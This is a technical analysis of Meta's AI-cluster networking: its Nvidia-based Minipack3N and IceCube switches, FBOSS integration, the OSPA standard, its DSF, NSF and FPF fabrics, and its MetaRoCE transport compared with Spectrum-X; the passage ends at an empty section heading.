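The Minipack3N handles 51.2 terabits per second through 64 ports of 800 gigabits each. Meta designed it, and Accton builds it. According to Meta (2025), it has the same system design as the Minipack3, a switch from the year before that uses Broadcom's Tomahawk5 chip. Celestica builds the Minipack3, so Meta changed the switch manufacturer as well as the chip supplier. Between the earlier Wedge 400 and 400C, Meta changed only the chip, and Celestica built both switches.

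Meta hasn't published a comparison of the two Minipack boards, but its general documents suggest what they can share. Meta's overview of its switch architecture lists the main parts as a processor module, a programmable controller, a small management computer, the switch chip, optics and sensors, fans and power supplies. The processor that runs FBOSS sits on a removable card, separate from the main board that carries the switch chip. Meta can therefore change the chip and keep the processor card, fans, power supplies and case much the same. Meta also supplies the main design for the programmable controller, so a manufacturer doesn't have to design one for each model.

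Most of the new hardware work is on the main board. Meta's published hardware requirements for its switches specify that the wiring between chip and ports must spread traffic evenly over the chip's packet memory. A layout that does this for a Tomahawk5 won't necessarily do it for a Spectrum-4. Engineers also have to tune the electrical signal on the path to every port. Converge Digest's *Meta Advances Open Network Fabrics for AI Clusters at OCP Summit 2025* (2025) notes that the switches in this family have no retimers, small chips that clean up a signal partway along the board. Leaving them out saves power but makes the tuning more important, because the switch chip has to drive the signal the whole distance by itself.

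### IceCube and the IcePack rack

IceCube doubles the capacity to 102.4 terabits per second, or 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second. According to Sunkad and Baldonado, one version uses Broadcom's Tomahawk6C chip and the other uses Nvidia's Spectrum-6. Meta presented both versions together, whereas the Nvidia version of the Minipack3 came a year after the Broadcom one.

The extra capacity comes from faster lanes. IT之家's *OCP峰会* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's announcements, says that each Spectrum-6 lane is twice as fast as a Spectrum-4 lane. An 800-gigabit port therefore needs four lanes instead of eight, and an eight-lane connector can hold two ports. IceCube's 128 ports would then fit in 64 connectors, the same number as on the Minipack3N.

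Faster lanes also allow more ways of dividing a connector. Meta's requirements for its 51.2-terabit generation list at most two ports per connector. The requirements for the next generation include eight 200-gigabit ports per connector, which would give a switch with 64 connectors 512 ports. Each plane of a two-tier network could then connect 131,072 network cards, compared with 8,192 with the Minipack3N. IceCube is therefore much better suited than the Minipack3N to a very large network with several planes, regardless of who makes its chip.

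The switches are blades that slide into IcePack, Meta's first liquid-cooled network rack. IcePack follows an Open Compute Project rack standard that Meta rates at about 92 kilowatts, more than three times the 28 kilowatts of its previous dedicated network racks. Meta's requirements allow 28 to 32 watts for the common types of optical module that carry two 800-gigabit ports, so 64 of them would use 1.8 to 2.0 kilowatts, not counting the switch chip.

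In Meta's liquid-cooled switches, cold plates must cover both the switch chip and the optical modules. The liquid may arrive at 40°C in a building that cools it with air, or at 30°C in one with its own liquid supply, so Meta can put these racks in both old and new halls. The leak-detection circuit must work even if the main processor or the management computer has crashed, and the hardware must be able to cut power to the switch chip without waiting for FBOSS. Manufacturers must include a way to simulate a leak so that engineers can test the response.

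Nvidia sells Spectrum-6 with either pluggable optical modules or co-packaged optics, which sit beside the chip. Nvidia says the co-packaged version has five times better power efficiency. The IcePack rack on display in 2025 used pluggable modules, according to ServeTheHome's *Meta IcePack Liquid-Cooled Networking Rack from OCP 2025*. If the Nvidia version of IceCube does too, Meta doesn't get that power saving, but it can replace a failed module without replacing the switch and buy modules from any manufacturer.

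### Spectrum-6 and the Vera Rubin clusters

Nvidia presented Meta's choice of Spectrum-6 as part of its Vera Rubin generation of AI computers. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, reported on October 12 that Meta "is adopting" the switch for a network that will connect directly to Vera Rubin machines. IT之家 adds that Spectrum-6 can serve clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs with Nvidia's multiplane technique, but neither report says how large Meta's clusters will be.

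In July, Nvidia named CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla as first adopters, but not Meta, in an announcement covered by *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026). Little can be concluded from the omission, since Nvidia introduced the names with "including" and described what those companies would do rather than what they had done. Meta may also have needed more time. CoreWeave, a cloud company, installed a finished liquid-cooled switch from Nvidia, the SN6600-LD, while Meta had to design its own blade and adapt its own software.

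### Bringing a new chip into FBOSS

Even with SAI, adding a chip takes a lot of work. Meta's requirements and developer guides describe roughly this sequence:

1. The chip maker supplies its development kit and SAI library. For the switches here, that is Nvidia's job.
2. Engineers add the chip to the FBOSS agent where necessary, so that the agent has a correct picture of its ports and features.
3. The switch's manufacturer writes drivers for the board and configuration files that tell FBOSS which sensors, fans and controllers it has. It also adapts the programs that manage optical modules and indicator lights.
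4. The manufacturer contributes code and tests to FBOSS and runs the hardware tests and benchmarks. It has two working days to respond when Meta's engineers comment on its code.
5. Prototypes go through three rounds of testing. In the first, the manufacturer must have the chip running with its development kit before it ships any switches to Meta, and must pass traffic through every port in a chain. The second round fixes faults that require a new board. The third prepares for mass production.
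6. Meta installs the switch in its data centers and from then on includes it in its regular FBOSS releases.

Step 4 requires the switch to pass every test for the features that the chip maker's development kit supports. If Nvidia's kit did not offer some function to outside software, the switch could still pass, even though FBOSS would be unable to use that function. A successful integration therefore proves that FBOSS can run a Spectrum chip as a switch, but not that it can use every feature Nvidia advertises for that chip.

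The third step is easy to underestimate because it doesn't involve packets. FBOSS needs information on, for instance, which sensor measures the temperature of port 12 and which controller resets the module there. The first prototypes also undergo a long-running test on 30 units.

Meta also asks manufacturers to provide the source code for the controllers, the diagnostics and the development kit. With the kit's source, Meta's engineers could trace a fault past the SAI library instead of waiting for the chip maker to find it. The requirements apply to switches in general and name no chip maker, so they don't show whether Nvidia has provided the source for its kit or how Nvidia and Accton divided the work on the Minipack3N.

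Nvidia treats the integration as its own engineering work. On October 13, 2026, it held a session at the Open Compute Project's summit called "NVIDIA SDK + FBOSS: Building Production-Ready AI Network Fabrics", according to Nvidia's (2026) published program. "Production-ready" is a stronger description than either company used in 2025, though it comes only from the title of a 15-minute talk.

Each additional chip also adds ongoing testing work. Based on Sherwood and colleagues' figures, offering IceCube with a choice of two chips instead of one would add about 4,800 tests to a full check of any FBOSS change, even though the blades may look nearly identical from the outside.

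### A standard for the rest of the switch

SAI covers only the switch chip. Fans, power, sensors and firmware differ between manufacturers' switches, so the third step has to start almost from scratch for each model. 林 (2026) explains in *Meta・MS・アリババが主導するスイッチ標準「OSPA」とは何か* that two switches with the same chip can look like entirely different machines to the network operating system if different companies built them.

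Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba are leading an effort within the Open Compute Project to fix this, called the Open Switch Platform Architecture (OSPA). It sets common interfaces for seven areas:

- power management
- access to the hardware
- the inventory of parts
- monitoring and control of temperature and other conditions
- firmware updates and recovery
- debugging
- security

The largest design change moves most management work from the small management computer to the main processor, where FBOSS runs. The small computer keeps only the few jobs that must continue when the main processor is down, such as controlling power, starting the main processor, recovering it when it stops responding and protecting the switch from leaks.

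OSPA also simplifies the wiring. Switch boards usually have several kinds of slow connection to their sensors and controllers, arranged differently on each model. Under OSPA, these connections all run to one programmable chip, which the main processor reads as if it were a block of memory. The standard describes the switch as a tree of its smallest manageable parts, so software could find a fan by looking it up in the tree instead of relying on code written for that model.

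Much of this resembles what Meta already does. Meta requires a programmable chip between the main processor and the other controllers, and its architecture documents developed from a specification called "BMC-Lite" (BMC is the usual abbreviation for the management computer). Meta would probably have to change less than the other two leaders if the standard were adopted in its present form.

For Meta's Nvidia-based switches, OSPA would mainly make it easier to change the company that builds the box, as SAI does for the company that makes the chip. The two standards together would save the most work when both companies change at once, as they did between the Minipack3 and the Minipack3N. OSPA would not give FBOSS access to more of a Spectrum chip's routing functions.

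Nvidia, Cisco, Arista and six other companies have taken part in the review. 林 does not name Broadcom among them, possibly because it sells chips rather than finished switches. Meta said on October 12 that version 1.0 had gone to the Open Compute Project, but 林 still described it on October 28 as a candidate under review. Telecompaper's *OCP embarks on effort to standardise switch platform layer* also calls it a draft. The Minipack3N came out a year too early to have used it, and even IceCube could have followed only a draft.

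### What FBOSS can use from Spectrum-X

FBOSS's control of Spectrum-4 and Spectrum-6 through SAI is well documented, but there is less evidence for the functions that distinguish Spectrum-X from ordinary Ethernet.

| Function | Where it runs | Evidence for use with FBOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forwarding | Switch chip | Meta confirms it for both chips |
| Adaptive routing | Switch chip, with suitable network cards | Meta uses adaptive routing in one type of fabric but does not tie it to Nvidia's chips |
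| Weights that account for distant link failures | Switch chip and switch software | Not covered in Meta's 2025 account |
| Congestion marks coordinated with adaptive routing | Switch chip and network card | Not covered in Meta's 2025 account |
| Choice of plane and a limit for each plane | Network card | Outside FBOSS, which runs only on switches |

Adaptive routing is the most important of these and the hardest to judge. In its 2025 post, Meta said its Non-Scheduled Fabric, a design for its largest AI clusters, supports adaptive routing. It also said it had worked with chip makers to extend SAI for that fabric. Converge Digest lists "load-adaptive routing" among the features the extensions enable. So FBOSS can very probably switch on adaptive routing in at least one maker's chips.

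Broadcom and Cisco chips can also choose paths by congestion, so this doesn't show that the chip is Nvidia's. Meta's term could also mean a method that chooses paths less often than Nvidia's, which chooses one for every packet. An example is flowlet switching, which Meta was testing by 2024.

SAI makes the question harder to answer from the outside. If FBOSS requests adaptive routing in general terms, each chip can implement it in its own way, and Nvidia's could use its fast queue readings without any FBOSS code for them. But any Nvidia-specific setting needs either an addition to SAI or a well-chosen default from Nvidia.

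Using weights for distant failures would require more than changing a setting, because software on the switch has to calculate them, and Meta's switches run Meta's own software. Meta would have to write the calculation, unless it already has something similar, and pass the weights to the chip in a form it can use.

### Announced and in service

Meta sometimes says clearly which switches are carrying traffic. When it announced the Wedge 400 and 400C, it said they were already deployed. In 2024 it said it "will deploy" the Minipack3 and Cisco's 8501, and a year later it wrote that those two had served as the foundation for its newest data center networks.

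Meta did not say in 2025 that the Minipack3N was in service. It said it was "introducing" the switch, and Nvidia wrote in a release the same day that Meta "will integrate" Spectrum switches. Converge Digest wrote that all the 51.2-terabit models serve as the backbone of Meta's networks, but it seems to have applied Meta's sentence about the two older models to the new one as well. If the Minipack3N kept to the Minipack3's schedule, it was in service by the fall of 2026. Meta's statement in February that it had adopted Spectrum-X also suggests this, although Meta did not name a switch.

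The evidence for IceCube is weaker still. Sunkad and Baldonado introduced it among innovations that "directly support" Meta's latest AI models, but the same list includes OSPA, which was still a draft. Nvidia's announcement ties Spectrum-6 at Meta to Vera Rubin machines. On October 19, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Inside Prometheus* that these machines were "arriving soon" at Prometheus, Meta's giant cluster in Ohio. Meta could have connected Spectrum-6 switches to older GPUs first, but neither company has said so. CoreWeave, by contrast, reports in *Liquid-Cooled Switching Doubles AI Network Bandwidth Per Rack* that it has deployed Nvidia's own Spectrum-6 switch with Vera Rubin machines.

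## Where the switches sit in Meta's AI clusters

Since 2024 Meta has described three scale-out fabrics for its AI clusters. They differ mainly in where data waits when a route is busy and in which device spreads the traffic over the links. Another layer of switches connects clusters in different buildings. The fabrics best suited to Nvidia's Spectrum chips have the least public detail.

| Network | Switch chips | Basis |
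|---|---|---|
| Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric | Broadcom Jericho3-AI and Ramon3 | Meta's description |
| Non-Scheduled Fabric | One or more of Broadcom Tomahawk5, Cisco G200 and Nvidia Spectrum-4 | Inference |
| Flattened Planar Fabric | Broadcom Tomahawk6C, Nvidia Spectrum-6 or both | Inference |
| Backend aggregation, between buildings | Broadcom Jericho3 | Meta's description |

### The Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric

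Meta announced the Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF) in October 2024 to prevent congestion instead of reacting to it. The design is based on chassis switches, large cabinets in which line cards hold the outside ports and fabric cards connect the line cards to each other. DSF turns each card into a separate switch, so the network can grow beyond a single cabinet (Meta, 2025). The line cards become leaf switches and the fabric cards become spine switches. The group appears to the rest of Meta's network as one very large switch.

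A packet crosses it as follows:

1. The packet travels from the GPU's network card to a leaf as ordinary Ethernet. The leaf puts it in a virtual output queue, which holds only packets of one traffic class for one port on one destination leaf.
2. The first leaf requests credits from the destination leaf. A credit is permission to send a certain amount of data.
3. The destination leaf grants credits only as fast as its port can pass data on. If ten leaves want to send to the same 400-gigabit port and share it equally, each gets 40 gigabits per second.
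4. Once it has credit, the first leaf cuts the packet into small cells and sends them through all the available spines.
5. The destination leaf puts the packet back together and delivers it to the card in the right order.

Because the cells use every link, large flows can't collide the way they do under ECMP. The queues also keep one flow from blocking another. If a GPU sends to both a congested destination and an idle one, packets for the congested destination wait at the first leaf for credits, while packets for the idle one leave immediately from a different queue, as long as the leaf has buffer space.

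Spectrum-X needs network cards that accept packets out of order, but DSF works with standard RoCE cards because its leaf switches put packets back in order. In conference slides, Meta (2025) listed this choice of endpoint hardware as one of DSF's advantages. DSF connects accelerators and network cards from several makers, including Meta's own MTIA chips.

FBOSS runs on all of DSF's switches. The leaf switches use Broadcom's Jericho3-AI, a chip with large buffers, and the spine switches use Broadcom's Ramon3. A Spectrum chip could not directly replace either one because it forwards ordinary Ethernet packets and does not use Broadcom's cells and credits.

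The first version of DSF supported up to about 4,000 GPUs. Engineers could join several such clusters with ordinary routing and ECMP, but then traffic between the clusters collided again, according to OCP. Meta instead added a second tier of spines that joins four groups into a single fabric. This fabric connects up to 18,432 accelerators at 800 gigabits per second each and has enough capacity for all of them to send at full speed. Meta has built clusters of this size that fill entire data center buildings.

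### The Non-Scheduled Fabric

Meta introduced the Non-Scheduled Fabric (NSF) in October 2025 for its largest clusters, such as Prometheus in Ohio. It has three tiers of Ethernet switches with small buffers and doesn't use credits, so a leaf can forward a packet as soon as it arrives. A packet between distant GPUs passes through five switches, going up from a leaf through the middle tier to the top, then back down through the middle tier to another leaf. Adaptive routing picks the links on the way up. Unlike in DSF, the network card has to handle packets that arrive out of order.

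Meta did not say in 2025 which chip NSF uses. Three switches in its range had the right speed: the Broadcom-based Minipack3, Cisco's 8501 and the Nvidia-based Minipack3N. The evidence for Nvidia's chip is circumstantial. Spectrum-4 does not fit into DSF, and Meta's newsroom mentioned the new Spectrum Ethernet switches when it announced fabrics for AI training, so NSF is the natural place for them. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* also mentions NSF and a Minipack3 developed with Nvidia (evidently the Minipack3N) in the same sentence, but does not say that NSF uses the switch.

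Meta also used the two older switches in its front-end networks, which connect servers to storage and users, so the Minipack3N could have gone there instead. Even if NSF does contain Spectrum-4, it may contain Broadcom's or Cisco's chips too.

### Scheduling and adaptive routing compared

Scheduling delays the start of a transfer because the first leaf has to send a request and wait for the answer. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so with 500 meters of fiber between two leaves, the round trip takes at least 5 microseconds. An 800-gigabit-per-second link could send 500 KB in that time. The delay hardly matters for a gigabyte of gradients, but it could more than double the time for a small message during inference.

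Meta says NSF has low round-trip latency but gives no measurements. IEEE ComSoc's *OCP 2025 Meta keynote* (2025) attributes the low latency to small buffers and the lack of scheduling. This is plausible because packets pass through five switches in both NSF and the largest version of DSF, so NSF does not save time by taking a shorter route. On a busy network, the advantage could shrink or disappear because packets in NSF may queue at switches along the way, while DSF holds excess traffic back at the first leaf.

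Holding traffic at the sending leaf requires large buffers. If 16 GPUs on different leaves each send 10 MB to the same GPU, the last leaf to finish may have to store most of its 10 MB until the others are done. In NSF the switches have little room for such a burst, so something else has to slow the senders, such as pauses, congestion control in the network cards or limits in the collective library.

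NSF can grow larger than DSF. Three tiers of 64-port switches can connect at most

$$\frac{64^3}{4} = 65{,}536 \text{ GPUs}$$

at 800 gigabits per second each, about three and a half times DSF's 18,432. Meta hasn't said how large its NSF clusters are, so 65,536 is only what the geometry allows.

The two designs also react differently to a broken link. DSF's Input Balanced Mode keeps any switch from receiving more traffic for a destination than it can forward. Suppose leaf D loses half its links to the spines. A second-tier spine that had four links' worth of capacity toward D now has two, but four links from another group still bring in traffic for D. The spine picks two of those four links at random and announces that they no longer lead to D. The switches at the other end of those links now have less capacity toward D, so they make the same kind of announcement to the leaves below them.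 Every leaf in the other group ends up with half its former capacity toward D and full capacity to everywhere else.

Nvidia's weighted adaptive routing has the same aim, but it adjusts how much traffic each port receives instead of closing some ports to a destination. Meta has not published a recovery time for Input Balanced Mode or explained how NSF handles distant failures. If NSF relied only on each switch's own queue readings, it could not detect distant bottlenecks.

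Distance makes adaptive routing harder. According to the slides from Meta's conference talk, limited power often forces the company to spread GPUs over large areas, so more packets are in flight and more of them can arrive out of order. At 800 gigabits per second over 10 kilometers, about 10 MB is in flight during one round trip, or some 2,400 packets of 4 KB. Meta concludes in the slides that such networks need custom transports with more flexible software than standard RDMA commands.

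This seems to conflict with the Fierce Network article, in which Dan Rabinovitsj, Meta's vice president of data center infrastructure, connects the new architecture to the challenge of building clusters "across such huge distances". But Meta's later description of Prometheus suggests that NSF covers fairly short distances and leaves the long links to other switches.

### The Flattened Planar Fabric

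Meta announced its third design, the Flattened Planar Fabric (FPF), in October 2026. Sunkad and Baldonado describe it as a multiplane fabric that allows larger clusters with lower latency. As in Nvidia's multiplane design, the network card picks a plane for each packet, and the packet travels up to a spine switch and back down. "Flattened" probably means that each plane has two tiers of switches instead of NSF's three, so a packet would pass through at most three switches instead of five.

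FPF may have eight planes. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report on Prometheus, links to an article about FPF headlined "Eight for one". Nvidia and Meta have also worked together on dividing traffic among up to eight planes. Eight links of 200 gigabits per second would match the 1.6-terabit speed of Nvidia's newer cards. If Meta built each plane from 512-port switches, FPF could connect 131,072 GPUs, about seven times as many as DSF. These are inferences, and Meta's actual clusters may differ.

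FPF was past the planning stage before the October announcement. The program for @Scale's August conference advertised a talk with "real-world performance results" from FPF networks. Meta is sharing with its cloud partners what it has learned from the design.

The evidence that FPF contains Spectrum-6 is indirect. Meta presented FPF together with IceCube. Dotson said Meta's next network will use Spectrum-6, and FPF is the newest network Meta has described. The simplest explanation is that Meta builds FPF from IceCube switches and uses Spectrum-6 in at least some of them.

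The Nvidia chip might do less in FPF than in NSF. According to the @Scale program, Meta's own transport, MetaRoCE, makes FPF possible on commodity Ethernet by moving the decisions into the network card. OpenAI's clusters use a similar approach with MRC, and Araujo and colleagues turned off dynamic routing in the switches there because it added nothing and they did not want two mechanisms rerouting the same traffic. If Meta has done the same, Spectrum-6's adaptive routing is unused in FPF, and the two versions of IceCube are nearly interchangeable. But Meta could also have left adaptive routing on to smooth out short bursts.

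### Joining buildings together

Packets for another building go up one more tier, to backend aggregation (BAG). Meta (2026) described BAG in a February 9 post about Prometheus. It uses ordinary Ethernet and can connect DSF and NSF clusters to each other. NSF's top-tier spines connect to it directly. In a DSF building, a group of edge switches reassembles packets from cells before sending them out. Meta's example joins five DSF buildings, which would hold 92,160 GPUs if full.

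BAG cannot carry all the traffic the GPUs can send. A cluster's internal capacity is typically about 4.5 times that of its links to BAG, and in Meta's NSF example the ratio is 4.98. If every GPU sent data to another building at once, each would get about 178 gigabits per second at the first ratio and 161 at the second, instead of 800. Meta accepts this because it divides its models so that little traffic has to leave a building.

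Large flows can collide again at this level because the routes between buildings lack DSF's cells and credits. Meta considers the problem less serious here because there is less traffic. It is working on "Hyperports", which combine several 800-gigabit ports into one so that a single large flow takes up a smaller share of its capacity.

BAG provides 16 to 48 petabits per second between two regions, equal to 20,000 to 60,000 links of 800 gigabits per second. Meta arranges these links in one of two ways, depending on site size and available fiber. It can connect each BAG switch to one counterpart in the other region, which is easy to manage, but a failure then affects a lot of capacity in one place. Or it can spread each switch's links over several counterparts, which leaves more routes open after a failure.

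Distance also determines the choice of chip. BAG uses PFC, so a switch has to store whatever arrives between the moment it sends a pause and the moment the pause takes effect. For regions 30 kilometers apart, a round trip takes 300 microseconds, during which one 800-gigabit port can receive

$$\frac{800 \times 10^9 \times 300 \times 10^{-6}}{8} = 30 \text{ MB.}$$

A hundred such ports would need 3 GB of buffer. Meta therefore uses Broadcom's Jericho3, which has deep buffers, in modular cabinets with up to 432 ports of 800 gigabits per second. It places BAG switches in each region, near the clusters they serve, because NSF's small buffers could not hold that much data.

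When links fail, the BAG switches use BGP to report how much capacity remains on each route, and they divide traffic in proportion. If one of two equal routes loses half its links, it receives a third of the traffic instead of half. Meta can also prevent black holes, in which a switch attracts traffic for a building it can no longer reach, by draining part of the BAG layer or making a switch advertise a building only under certain conditions.

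The BAG design in this post uses no Nvidia switch chips, although Nvidia sells Spectrum-XGS for this purpose. Eight days later, Meta said it had adopted Spectrum-X across its "footprint", but it evidently did not mean this layer.

### Prometheus in late 2026

Prometheus grew from tens of thousands of GPUs in February, according to Meta's post, to hundreds of thousands by October 19, according to Lee and colleagues. The GPUs occupy conventional data halls, buildings designed for AI and quickly erected structures that Fierce Network calls tents. Meta has finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse models. It plans to reach about a million GPUs and a gigawatt of power. At 800 gigabits per second each, a million GPUs could send 800 petabits per second, far more than the maximum of 48 petabits per second that BAG provides between two regions.

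Prometheus already contains many Nvidia network cards. In Catalina, Meta's version of Nvidia's GB200 system, each GPU has two 400-gigabit ConnectX-7 cards. Two cards would suit DSF, which has two identical planes in each group, although Meta has not published the wiring. But ConnectX-7 is older than the card Nvidia used in its multiplane tests, so having these cards doesn't show that Meta uses Nvidia's method of choosing a plane.

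Meta's first large runs on Prometheus spent more than 85% of their time on useful work in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. They were interrupted once every 47,000 GPU-hours on average, and Meta has since raised that to 54,000. At the newer rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 32 minutes. The Llama 3 run in 2024 works out to about 51,000 GPU-hours per interruption, so individual GPUs are roughly as reliable as before, if Meta counted the same kinds of events. Jobs stop more often mainly because they are larger. These figures cover interruptions from all causes, and Meta has not said how many came from the network.

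### Inside the rack

Traffic between GPUs in the same NVLink group does not enter any of these fabrics or pass through Spectrum switches. In Catalina, NVLink joins 72 GPUs across two neighboring racks. ServerNews, citing The Register, reports that Prometheus has more than 600,000 NVLink connections and that even a slight loss of signal quality made them disconnect and reconnect often. A single failed GPU could also stop work in the whole group, so Meta runs 64 of the 72 and keeps eight as spares.

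Tahan, the Ethernet switch inside the rack in Meta's own MTIA 300 system, handles 51.2 terabits per second, enough for eight accelerators at 6.4 terabits per second each. Sunkad and Baldonado also previewed a later design with 72 accelerators per rack and 102.4-terabit switch chips. At the same speed per accelerator, each rack would need at least five of those chips.

Meta plans to move these systems toward Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN), an Open Compute Project effort to agree on packet headers, error handling and ways to prevent data loss inside a rack. Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and OpenAI all belong to ESUN, so Meta could eventually have several suppliers inside the rack too. According to the @Scale program, the network cards in the MTIA 300 system can already serve either the links inside the rack or the scale-out network.

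## MetaRoCE, Meta's own way of moving data between GPUs

Ethernet switches forward packets without checking whether they arrive. The network cards at each end check this using a transport protocol, a set of rules for numbering a message's packets, setting the sending speed, confirming which packets arrived and resending the rest. Standard RoCE's protocol is designed for packets that arrive in order. On August 24, 2026, Meta published a replacement called MetaRoCE, which sends packets over many routes and still works when some are lost.

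Despite its name, MetaRoCE is a new design, whereas OpenAI and its partners built MRC by extending RoCE. In MRC, Araujo and colleagues kept only the RDMA write commands that their training jobs used. MetaRoCE also supports the Send command. With a write, the sender specifies where the data goes in the other machine's memory. With a Send, the receiver sets up buffers in advance and normally matches messages to them in order, which fails when one message overtakes another. MetaRoCE packets therefore identify the buffer they belong in. Programs that use the existing RDMA commands need no changes, according to ServerNews' summary of Meta's announcement.

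### How a message crosses the network

A write works roughly as follows:

1. The sending card cuts the message into packets. Each packet carries the memory location where its data belongs.
2. The card picks a path for each packet by writing a port number into its header. The switches use ordinary ECMP, so packets with the same number follow the same links, and a different number usually leads to different ones. In a fabric with several planes, the card picks the plane too.
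3. For each path, the card keeps a window, which limits how much unconfirmed data it may have on that path, and an estimate of the round-trip time. If one path slows down, the card sends less there and more elsewhere.
4. The receiving card writes each packet straight into memory, in whatever order the packets arrive.
5. The receiving card returns acknowledgments. These include a string of 256 bits for each path, which shows which packets have arrived, and the share of the receiver's bandwidth that this sender may use.
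6. The sender resends only the missing packets.

Step 2 uses the same hashing that makes large flows collide on ordinary Ethernet. The hashing does less harm here because each connection uses many port numbers, and the card can stop using one that leads to a busy link.

RDMA software often opens dozens of queue pairs between two machines to increase throughput or keep message streams separate, and each queue pair must detect congestion separately. MetaRoCE can instead carry many independent streams, such as one for each collective operation, over a single connection with one congestion controller.

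### One lost packet out of six

Suppose a card sends six packets of 4,096 bytes, alternating between paths A and B. Path B is slow, and a switch on path A drops packet 3. This is the situation when packet 5 arrives:

| Packet | Number on its path | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Arrived |
| 2 | B1 | Waiting in a queue |
| 3 | A2 | Lost |
| 4 | B2 | Waiting in a queue |
| 5 | A3 | Arrived |
| 6 | B3 | Waiting in a queue |

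If the packets were numbered only 1 to 6, the receiver would be missing 2, 3 and 4 and could not tell the lost packet from the two late ones. Resending all three would waste bandwidth, and waiting would delay the message. A rule that declares a loss only after a gap of six packets would never apply in a message this short.

With separate numbers for each path, the arrival of A3 without A2 shows that A2 is lost, because packets that pass through the same queues don't normally overtake each other. Path B shows no gap because nothing has arrived on it yet. The sender resends packet 3 alone, and the receiving card writes it 8,192 bytes from the start of the message.

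The method can't by itself detect the loss of the last packet on a path. If the switch had dropped packet 5 instead, no later packet on path A would have revealed the gap, and the sender would have needed a timer or more traffic on that path. With more paths, a larger share of packets are the last on their path. MRC typically uses 128 to 256 paths per connection. If MetaRoCE used 128, a 4 MB message would put about eight packets on each, so about one packet in eight would be the last on its path.

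Using many paths also takes up memory on the card. *Congestion Control for Spraying with Congested Paths* raises this problem for keeping a window for each path. With 128 paths, the 256-bit strings alone would take 4 KB per connection. MRC stores only a few bits per path. MetaRoCE carries many streams over one connection, which helps because the card has fewer connections to track.

### Control in the switch or in the card

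Nvidia's design differs from Meta's mainly in what happens inside a plane:

| | Spectrum-X | MetaRoCE |
|---|---|---|
| Path within a plane | The switch picks it by queue length | The card picks it by each path's window and delay |
| Plane | The card picks it | The card picks it |
| Full buffer | PFC pauses the sender | The switch drops packets and the card resends them |
| Congestion records | One per plane for each destination | One per path |

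Khashab and colleagues prefer a lossless network because spraying makes a lost packet look like a late one. This reasoning holds when the switch does the spraying, since the card can't tell which route a packet took. It doesn't apply to MetaRoCE, whose separate sequences make it possible to distinguish lost packets from late ones. Khashab and colleagues also object that transports controlled from the card typically lack information about individual paths, but MetaRoCE has it.

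Their argument about speed is harder to answer because, at its best, Nvidia's design absorbs a burst of traffic before any network card could detect it, without losing a packet, and the card needs very little memory for this.

Meta's strongest argument for MetaRoCE is that the network card measures delay along the whole route, since round-trip time includes every queue between the two cards. A switch can read only its own queues. MetaRoCE also avoids the damage that pauses can do to unrelated traffic, and it requires little from the switches. According to ServerNews, it can run even in cloud clusters where the user can't control the network's configuration. That would be useful to Meta, which shares its fabric designs with cloud partners.

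### When a link fails

For a break in one of the switch's own links, Spectrum-X is faster, because a card has to notice missing packets first. MRC, which also leaves this to the card, bypasses a failed path in a few tens of microseconds. That costs little. With 800 gigabits per second spread over 128 paths, each path carries 6.25 gigabits per second, so a path that fails for 30 microseconds loses about

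$$\frac{6.25 \times 10^9 \times 30 \times 10^{-6}}{8} \approx 23 \text{ KB,}$$

or six packets.

The card has the advantage when the break is farther away, because a Spectrum leaf then has to wait for BGP, while the card detects missing packets the same way wherever the break is.

The best large-scale evidence for letting the network card handle failures comes from MRC. Araujo and colleagues describe a 75,000-GPU training job that started with no information on the cards about which links were broken. Each connection lost fewer than five packets in the first minute, and within a couple of minutes the loss rate was well below one packet in 25 million. OpenAI's engineers now give broken links between switches a low priority for repair.

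MetaRoCE may not handle broken links quite as well. In OpenAI's clusters, the card sets each packet's exact route, so it can determine which links a failing path uses. With ECMP, the card can only change a port number. The new number may lead back to the same broken link, and the card can't report which cable needs fixing.

Rerouting by the switches, which OpenAI turned off, could also interfere. Araujo and colleagues explain that the card first moves its traffic off a failed path, then the switches update their routes and upset the balance the card has just restored. Meta's FBOSS switches normally use BGP to route around failures, so MetaRoCE could run into the same problem unless Meta has changed how they reroute. Meta could use SRv6, the routing method that OpenAI uses, since Sunkad and Baldonado report that FBOSS already supports it in Meta's regional backbones.

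### When many cards send to one

When 16 cards send to the same GPU at once, they have to slow down, because choosing better paths doesn't help. In MetaRoCE, the receiver divides its bandwidth among the senders, so each of 16 equal senders on an 800-gigabit network gets 50 gigabits per second.

However, the senders don't have this information when they start. If all 16 send at full speed for a round trip of 8 microseconds, 12.8 MB arrives at the last switch while only 0.8 MB can leave. The other 12 MB has to fit in the switch's buffer. With 256 senders, the excess would be about 204 MB, and a switch with small buffers would drop much of it.

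The same burst can occur on Spectrum-X, but there PFC pauses the senders, which can also stop traffic headed elsewhere. Congestion control should limit these pauses, but Khashab and colleagues designed it for the short bursts of collective operations, not for extreme cases in which many cards send to one.

Whether Nvidia's approach or MetaRoCE's is better depends on how much data the senders send before the first reply. Meta's collective library already limits this amount, which makes large overflows less likely and favors MetaRoCE. Without such limits, Nvidia's approach would be safer for the receiver's own traffic, while MetaRoCE's would be safer for other traffic.

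### Short messages

Fast decisions in the switch should help short messages most. At 800 gigabits per second, a card sends 64 KB in about 0.7 microseconds, before the first acknowledgment can return, so MetaRoCE can only spread such a message using information from earlier traffic. A Spectrum switch can still react to its queues while the packets are passing through. However, the card chooses the plane in Nvidia's design, and that choice is also slow to adapt for small transfers.

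Losing a packet also delays short messages proportionally more than long ones. If a message would have arrived after 9 microseconds, detecting the loss and resending the packet adds at least another round trip, which nearly doubles the time. The same delay hardly matters in a transfer that lasts several milliseconds.

But most short messages shouldn't lose packets in a well-run network. In simulations without failures, spraying without congestion information works nearly as well as Nvidia's method. MetaRoCE's shared connections should also help, because traffic from one stream keeps the estimates current for the others. Spectrum-X probably has an advantage here on a busy network, especially for inference, but nobody has published a direct comparison to show how large it is.

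### Tests and early hardware

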